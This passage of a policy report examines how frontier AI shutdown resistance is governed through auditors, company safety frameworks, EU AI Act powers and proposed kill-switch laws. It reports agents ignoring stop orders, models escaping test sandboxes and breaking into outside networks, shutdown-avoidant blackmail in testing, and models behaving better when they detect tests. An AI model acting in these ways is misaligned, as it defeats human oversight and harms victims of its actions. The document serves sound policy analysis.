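| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI gave credits | The public, after redactions | No public body | No special rule |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The state gets a yearly report from each designated organisation | The state, under rules still to come | No special rule |
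| New York, S10373 (proposed) | The developer, from an accredited list after 2028 | The developer, whatever the result | State officials on request; the public gets a summary | The state office | The developer, through penalties |
| California panel (proposed) | Possibly state officials | The developer, with a surcharge | Not settled | The state, by revoking a licence | Not settled |
| EU Code | The developer | The developer at least gives free access | The AI Office, through the Model Report | No licensing body | The developer, under the AI Act |
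| Audit of a US listed company | Independent directors | The company | The public gets the auditor's opinion | The oversight board | The company and sometimes the auditor |

New York's proposal comes closest to the accounting system but has no equivalent of the independent directors. As the last column shows, investors can sometimes sue an auditor over a false opinion, whereas none of the AI arrangements makes a careless evaluator clearly answerable to people harmed by a model. Heavy liability would deter small nonprofits from evaluating models, so losing a licence is probably the more practical sanction for now.

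When a US listed company changes its auditor, it must announce the change and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. This rule would be easy to copy for frontier developers, which can drop an evaluator without telling anyone. If a developer had to disclose that it had dropped an evaluator, and the evaluator could respond, the developer would have more reason not to withdraw access.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, also provides evidence for assigning auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the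 factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of assignment.

Testing a frontier model is harder than auditing emissions or financial accounts, where auditors know what to measure or have rules to follow. Someone testing for shutdown resistance has to invent scenarios, decide what counts as stopping, and allow for a model that may behave better when it detects signs of a test, so even an honest and independent evaluator can get the wrong answer.

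### Scarce evaluators, young standards and false comfort

Strict rules on independence will exclude some of the few people able to evaluate frontier AI, because most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) acknowledges. The commentary argues that a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would create a market for outside verification, which would draw engineers and auditors into the field. That is plausible over several years, but not in time to staff near-term audits.

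A shortage of evaluators also makes it harder to discipline them. If a state had three qualified organisations and revoked the licence of one, the other two would each have to take on half as much work again, so officials might tolerate poor work instead. California could begin with narrower licences, so that a firm good at checking records could audit compliance even if it couldn't probe a model's internals. It could also require evaluators' staff to wait before joining a developer they have assessed, but let evaluators hire experienced people from developers as long as those people don't assess their former employer.

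Immature standards are a better argument against certificates than against audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise, but an evaluator does not need an agreed safety standard to check whether a developer reported its shutdown trials accurately. Such checks can start now, and they should help to produce the better tests needed for a pass mark. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to learn which standards make sense was to build a trial system and gather evidence. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory outside testing for four risks, including loss of control, with the power to block a release.

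A favourable report may also protect a company more than it protects the public. Under an early version of SB 813, private bodies would have certified models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. A developer could have benefited from this presumption even if the shutdown test used to certify its model had missed the situation in which the model later failed. Legislators dropped the presumption, and the June draft required a public notice that the state's standards were not an endorsement of any model.

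Without the presumption, a developer could still show a jury a good report as evidence of care, and it would be odd to forbid that. The wording of the report therefore matters a great deal. No current test can support the statement "This model is safe to shut down." A careful evaluator would state which version it tested, what access it had, how many stop orders it sent and what it had no time to try. A customer who reads that the evaluator never interrupted a job longer than ten minutes knows to keep a separate off switch for overnight jobs.

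## Voluntary commitments and their limits

Many of the practices described so far began as promises, and some are still only promises. For example, developers decide whether CAISI can test a model early, and they usually decide how much an outside evaluator sees. A promise can bind a company if it is public and specific, if outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it, and if breaking it has consequences for the company. "We take shutdown seriously" is too vague to meet the first condition. A company could instead promise, "We will not release an agent that ignores more than 1% of stop orders, and we will publish the logs." That promise is specific and outsiders could check it, but it binds the company only if customers, employees or a court would react to a breach.

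### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

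The deadline made it easy to check who had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, includes frameworks from twelve companies, though xAI's was a draft. Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 signatories, so the other six signatories had not published one.

Counting published policies gives companies too much credit, because a company can meet a deadline with a weak policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, rated the policies' content. In its press release, published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises*, the group credits OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing model autonomy and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

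The Seoul commitments therefore made it fairly easy to see which companies were late, but set no penalty for lateness. The same was true of a promise made at the Bletchley summit in 2023, where four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly cites a Politico report that three of them had still not given the British institute pre-release access by late April 2024.

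### Three frameworks and one ignored stop order

The current frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). None sets a threshold for shutdown resistance, though OpenAI's comes closest to naming it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) describes new research categories for dangers such as self-replication, including models that prevent their own shutdown. However, only the three "tracked" categories trigger safeguards: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

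| Framework | Closest threshold | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Anthropic describes the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring in a Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
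| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The model is stealthy and aware enough of its surroundings that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control" | Google assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards if it is unacceptable | An unnamed "governance function" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None, because shutdown resistance is only a research topic | Further research | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight from a board committee |

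Suppose tests show that a new office agent openly ignores 5% of genuine stop orders. At Anthropic, the result would belong in the next Risk Report as evidence about the model's tendencies, but it would not show that the model could commit catastrophic sabotage. It would not meet Google's threshold, which concerns stealth, because the agent ignores the orders openly. For OpenAI, it would be an interesting research finding. All three companies could choose to hold the agent back, but this result would not oblige them to under their frameworks.

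Google can still release a model that crosses its threshold if it judges either that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Shutdown tests would be useful evidence for the second judgement. This review applies to public release and high-risk internal use, but Google can continue to develop the model without it.

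*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of the research group GovAI, calls the threshold's definition "notably vague" and points out that Google does not say which tests it would use to apply the threshold. The writer also asks who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree. Without that information, an outsider could not tell whether someone had waived the rule or had judged the risk acceptable.

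Anthropic is more specific about who decides. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report as well as the two officers. At least 200 employees see the full report, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading. Outside review is required only for models that can largely automate AI research, and only if the public version leaves out important information or the trust asks for a review.

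### How the promises changed

In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its main promise, which was not to release any model above "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any such adjustment.

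OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only dangers that OpenAI has named and can measure. This limit matters for shutdown resistance, which OpenAI has named but has not made a tracked category. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible and praises its attention to misalignment in internal use. But it also says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

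Google's revisions moved in the other direction on this subject. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, said the company was preparing for misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". Yet the framework they were introducing, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), described its misalignment section as "illustrative only" and attached no conditions for release. The April 2026 version added the threshold and the review described above.

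Anthropic made the largest change. Its first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompted more tests, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first described required those safeguards. It also admitted some small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of these revisions and lapses, so its record is unusually easy to check.

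The February 2026 rewrite went much further. The old policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

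Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic warned that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the old threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The policy was becoming more demanding just as Anthropic replaced it, although the company had been considering changes since before it issued that warning.

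In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz sees Anthropic's rewrite of the policy as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, replied that the old strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. Other critics point out that if the promise to pause had always depended on competitors, Anthropic could have said so in the first version.

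Karnofsky may be right about the best strategy, but the complaint about trust remains. A commitment to pause is useful mainly because it still applies when pausing becomes expensive. If the company can drop it at that point, employees and governments should give less weight to its next commitment. The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to deploy an intolerably risky model, which did not depend on what competitors did.

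Anthropic still promises to delay models that could largely automate AI research, but only under either of two conditions. The first is that it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case for safety. The second is that all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither condition covers the more likely situation, in which at least one close competitor lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but an outsider could not show that it had failed to consider one.

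### OpenAI's promise to halt

In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested this promise. Several critics quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) thought that at least one of the models involved had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not directly answer whether any had.

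The wording was open to interpretation. To count as critical, a model must be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The Midas Project's director thought the models plainly qualified, but conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. He had been involved in a similar dispute in February, when critics accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the model could not work independently for long enough to require them.

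On 7 August, OpenAI partially paused internal work with a different model, Astra, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the critical level of cyber capability. Eleven days later, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it meant to release.

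The same announcement said that staff are now expected to pause an activity if they receive a top-priority alert about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, OpenAI's on-call responders had let a suspicious run continue, and the new rule makes pausing the default in such cases. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

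These measures show that a voluntary framework can slow a company down, but not that OpenAI kept its promise as most readers would have understood it. Some training of Astra continued under stricter security controls, and the promise requires OpenAI only to specify standards before it resumes development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level, and the model went on sale two days later. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, so OpenAI had not given it to the models that broke into Hugging Face.

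Outsiders also depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they knew about the pause. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which applies the framework. OpenAI denies this. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If developers published that documentation, outsiders could check whether a pause had met its purpose.

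### Why a developer might not wait alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have an agent that sometimes ignores stop orders, and would each need three months to fix it. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

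If B delays, A does better by delaying too (4 against 3), because both can then sell a safer product without either falling behind. If B releases, A does better by releasing (2 against 0). The same holds for B, so the outcome is stable if both delay or both release. Both developers prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second if neither trusts the other.

If A believes that B will delay with probability p, delaying is worth 4p to A and releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Delaying is therefore better only when p is above two-thirds. A promise from B that A can check would raise p. A penalty for releasing would lower the probability required. A penalty of 1 point lowers it to one-third, and a penalty above 2 points makes delaying better whatever B does.

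Trust is harder to maintain when there are more competitors. If a developer has four competitors and any one of them can spoil the benefit of waiting, a 90% chance that each will wait gives only about a 66% chance that all four will, assuming they decide independently.

In a harsher market, releasing alone might be worth 5 instead of 3. Each developer would then do better by releasing, regardless of what the other did, and a promise without a penalty would not change either one's decision. The argument for voluntary commitments therefore depends on which payoffs the companies face.

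OpenAI's conduct suggests that waiting alone, at least briefly, does less harm than either version implies. It paused training in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September without a matching promise from its competitors. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which careless developers overtake careful ones that stop, "has not yet arisen". But a two-week delay is a weak test, and a year's delay might produce the result Anthropic expects.

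### The Paris Call

An agreement among all the leading developers would address the competition problem. On 9 November 2026, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web also reported a safety group's complaint that the agreement lacks teeth.

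The Paris Call is public, but it does poorly on the other two criteria. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a signatory that never arranged an outside test could claim that none had been appropriate. The Seoul commitments at least set a deadline, after which anyone could count the missing documents.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. In the example above, OpenAI and Anthropic would each need to be fairly confident that Google would also wait, and the Call gives them no new reason to be. The shared alerts may still be useful, because a company that learns how another's agents escaped can check its own systems even if some competitors don't take part.

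### Training the model and keeping its weights

Developers can adopt some measures without an agreement with competitors, because these measures cost little or improve the product. The obvious example is training an agent to stop when told, which customers also want. Anthropic's success in training its newer models not to blackmail is encouraging.

OpenAI announced in August that it was applying its alignment methods at more stages of training, with more attention to honesty and to models that exploit flaws in how they are scored. The announcement included no before-and-after figures for stop orders. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in the shutdown test by Biyani and colleagues, but that test did not isolate the effect of any one training method. There is therefore good evidence that training works in Anthropic's own scenarios, but only indirect evidence that it works against shutdown resistance in general.

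In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. When retiring a model, the company also interviews it about its development and use and records any stated preferences about future models, though it does not promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were broadly neutral about its retirement and included a request for more support for users who had become attached to it.

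Anthropic linked the commitments partly to shutdown-avoidant behaviour like that Opus 4 showed in testing. It hoped a model would have less reason to resist replacement if replacement were not permanent. Anthropic also wanted to preserve old models for research, help users who valued them, and take precautions in case models have interests that matter morally.

No published experiment has shown that keeping a model's weights makes it less likely to resist shutdown, and the earlier results give some reason for doubt. Clear instructions kept resistance at zero even when Google DeepMind's researchers told models they would be wiped and replaced. If a model resists shutdown to finish a repair, storing a copy of it does not address that reason, because the repair remains unfinished. A promise to keep the weights could help more if the model is playing a character afraid of deletion or has a real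 preference for continuing to exist.

Researchers could easily test whether promising to keep a model's weights makes it less likely to resist replacement. They could run the same replacement scenario 1,000 times, tell the model in half the runs that its weights will be kept, and compare the rates of resistance. They would also need to check whether the model believed them. Outsiders cannot readily confirm that Anthropic has kept the weights, so they must rely almost entirely on the company's word. But storage is cheap, and the other reasons for keeping the weights would remain even if the experiment found no effect.

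### What voluntary measures gave the law

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they gave legislators examples to work from. METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, two years before California passed SB 53. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Without several years of examples, legislators would have had to guess what a company could reasonably write in a framework, and the developers who signed the EU Code would have had less practice justifying a release.

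Companies can also revise a policy faster than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some revisions strengthened the policy, such as an April change that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But a company can also remove a promise that has become inconvenient, and outsiders have no vote on the change.

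SB 53 reduces that freedom by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to justify material changes. Two of the three leading companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definitions in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a section on loss of control, and OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework would still cover practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The GovAI critique calls this separation unnecessary and notes that Google appears to have kept a single framework.

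The separation affects which promises a court could enforce. A developer that skipped shutdown tests it had promised only in its voluntary policy could argue that SB 53 did not cover the promise, and critics might have to rely on bad publicity again.

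## Legal powers to shut down or withdraw a model

A company that breaks a voluntary promise mostly risks bad publicity. Governments in Europe and the United States have therefore taken or sought the power to stop a model. News reports usually call this a "kill switch", a phrase that covers four separate things: a developer's technical ability to stop a model, a duty to prove that ability, a government's power to order a stop, and liability for damage.

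A government can have some of these legal powers and duties without the others. For example, EU officials can order a model off the market, but the AI Act doesn't require developers to rehearse switching it off. The table shows which powers and duties existed in early December 2026.

| | EU | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep or prove the ability to stop a model | No explicit duty, though developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | Recommended | Proposed in a House bill |
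| Power to order a stop | In force for models on the EU market | Recommended | Proposed, but officials used export controls to similar effect in June |
| Liability afterwards | Fines, and compensation under product liability law | Lawsuit against OpenAI pending | Daily penalties proposed |

### What the European Commission can order

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a developer, and it can fine a company whose answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

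If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. European officials could therefore run their own shutdown test on a model, which SB 53 gives California's officials no power to do.

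Article 93 of the EU AI Act empowers the European Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has shown to be a serious concern, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A restriction might limit a model to vetted customers. If the Act's definitions for AI systems also apply to models, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also disables the model for customers who already have it.

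Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments during the dialogue, *Article 93(3)* lets the Commission make them binding and close the matter. For example, a company whose agent ignored stop orders could promise to install an off switch outside the agent's reach and keep selling the agent. For most findings of shutdown resistance, that would be better than a withdrawal.

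A company that refuses a request to shut down or withdraw a model can be fined. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. But a fine doesn't shut the model down, so the power still depends on the developer's cooperation.

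Using this power may also be slow. The recital reproduced by Springlex gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before officials act, except in urgent cases. By comparison, OpenAI's agents were locked out three days after they found Hugging Face's credentials in July.

Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but says the office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

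### Do the powers cover tests inside a company?

The first serious use of these powers concerns the summer's escapes from test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

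On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The reported plans rest on unnamed sources, and nobody has found that either company broke the law.

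The companies have a substantial defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for such work. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased research model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on sale, and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation.

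The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that developers' duties cover a model's "entire lifecycle", from the start of large-scale pre-training until the developer retires the model. The Act partly supports this view by requiring developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. It also excludes tests in real-world conditions from the research exemption, but that phrase was written for planned trials outside a laboratory. It does not clearly cover a test that a company meant to keep in a sandbox but that accidentally reached another firm's servers.

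The sources Stanciuc quotes suggest a narrower argument, that the escapes could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This seems more promising to me for a developer that already sells models in Europe, because the Commission could ask whether it had properly assessed the risks of those models. Most of the remaining agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had planned to launch that week, so it would find the research exemption harder to invoke for at least that model.

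Even if the Commission wins this argument, withdrawal would be an odd remedy for a model that is not on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem. A developer could comply with that order without withdrawing any product from customers.

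### California's path from SB 1047 to a shutdown proposal

In 2024, two years before the current proposals, California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the digest on Legiplex. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, including modified versions, but not copies held by others. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

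Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no shutdown requirement.

After the escapes of summer 2026, Newsom returned to the idea. In executive order N-9-26 of 18 September, he asked for recommendations on independent oversight and a possible kill switch. The order gave no official the power to stop a model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named the four experts who would advise the state and listed requiring companies to build an emergency shutoff among the ideas under consideration.

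The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the experts and the emergency office that receives incident reports. It includes proposals on shutdown.

- **Trigger.** The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry.
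- **Decision-maker.** State officials would give the order, so the company would no longer have the last word.
- **Containment protocols.** Companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing risks and shutting down their models.
- **Proof.** Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency.

The report also recommends a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, along with the 48-hour reporting deadline and the licensing of auditors. California cannot order an emergency shutdown under these recommendations until the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it.

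The reported trigger, a company's refusal, would not have been met in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI did not refuse to stop its agents, because it did not notice the attack until after Hugging Face had cut them off. A duty to rehearse containment might have helped OpenAI notice sooner. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, criticises the Californian and federal proposals more generally for undefined triggers and untested controls.

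According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), safety advocates welcomed the report, and Newsom urged Congress and President Trump to adopt it or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". Governor-elect Becerra promised to work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic said it was encouraged but cited independent evaluation as its example, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

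### An American order that took two models offline

The closest thing so far to a government shutdown of a frontier model came under a US law meant for exports. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning. A company can evidently cut off customers from models that run on its own or its partners' servers, and in this case it took about seven hours at most.

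The dispute was over the reason for the directive. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that Amazon researchers had discovered the method.

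The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced by Willison (2026). Officials may have learned something in the meantime, so the reversal does not prove the order was a mistake. But customers lost access to two models for more than two weeks, and the public never saw the evidence needed to judge whether this was justified. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

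Export controls are also poorly suited to withdrawing a dangerous model. The directive covered foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A company with such controls could comply with the next such order and keep the model running for most of its American customers, so the order would help little if the model itself were dangerous.

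### The federal bills and state law

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

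Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. Penalties could reach $2 million for each day a company broke the rules and $20 million for ignoring an emergency order.

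Those penalties would hurt some companies much more than others. A system that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, far less than its operator would pay for defying an order. At $10 billion a year, the system would bring in about $27 million a day, and its operator could pay the full penalty and still have revenue left. A court order or the prospect of criminal charges would probably matter more than the penalty to a company of that size.

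The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, and it counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have covered that breach, which began inside a structured test with an unreleased model. A similar exclusion keeps most shutdown experiments out of California's incident reports. It does less harm there, because a missing report is easier to fix than a missing power to stop an attack in progress.

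In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, so he will have another chance if it fails.

Whether California may act on its own depends partly on another bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have overridden state rules for three years. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal rules, but Broadband Breakfast noted a week later that no bill text had followed. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, though he would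 reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter rules.

An emergency shutdown order does not obviously belong to any of the three areas in the FRONTIER Act's original list, but a duty to prove to an outside auditor that a model can be shut down might. If Congress passed the version with that list, California could be able to order shutdowns but unable to check in advance that they would work.

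### OpenAI's answers to Congress and California's lawsuit

Two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI about the July break-in. The company replied on 2 September that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). OpenAI had already said publicly that it planned monitoring systems that respond in tiers, and that it eventually wanted them to shut down models autonomously when problems were severe. For now, people make shutdown decisions under the 30-minute rule the company adopted in August.

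OpenAI did not give the two representatives the logs of the incident. It had reason to be careful, since the logs could expose security flaws and details of another company's systems. It had also let METR's investigators read many transcripts on its premises. But legislators deciding whether to require an automatic off switch need to know when one would have activated in July, and without the logs they have to rely on OpenAI's account. A confidential reading room, like the arrangement for METR, would have met most of the security concerns.

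In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, Lost Coast Outpost reports. The central allegation, according to the Los Angeles Times, is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A judgment may be years away.

After an attack, a lawsuit can make a company pay for having had no working off switch and force it to hand over records that it refused to give legislators. Liability also covers tests inside a company more easily than product rules do, because the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model was on sale. Gori told Soares that in Europe a manufacturer can argue under the Product Liability Directive that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough, or whether someone should examine what the company did to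 prevent it. A tested shutdown procedure would be good evidence for a company making that argument.

### One shutdown order from detection to confirmation

Suppose California has enacted the November proposals. A developer runs 40,000 copies of an office agent in its own data centre and on the servers of two cloud companies. At 2 a.m. its monitoring system reports that some copies are using stolen passwords to enter a hospital supplier's network.

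Staff first have to confirm that the report is true. By 2:30 they have matched the agents' actions with login records at the supplier, and they pause the 60 copies involved. They do not know whether the other 39,940 will do the same. The developer wants to keep the product running while it investigates, and the supplier reports the attack to the state.

To decide whether the incident is an emergency, a state official needs the login records, the model version, and an estimate of what else the agent can reach. If the developer will not stop the remaining copies, the official can issue an order. It should name the version, everywhere it runs, the deadline and any exceptions, because an order to "shut down the AI" would leave engineers guessing whether they must also stop a research copy with no internet connection.

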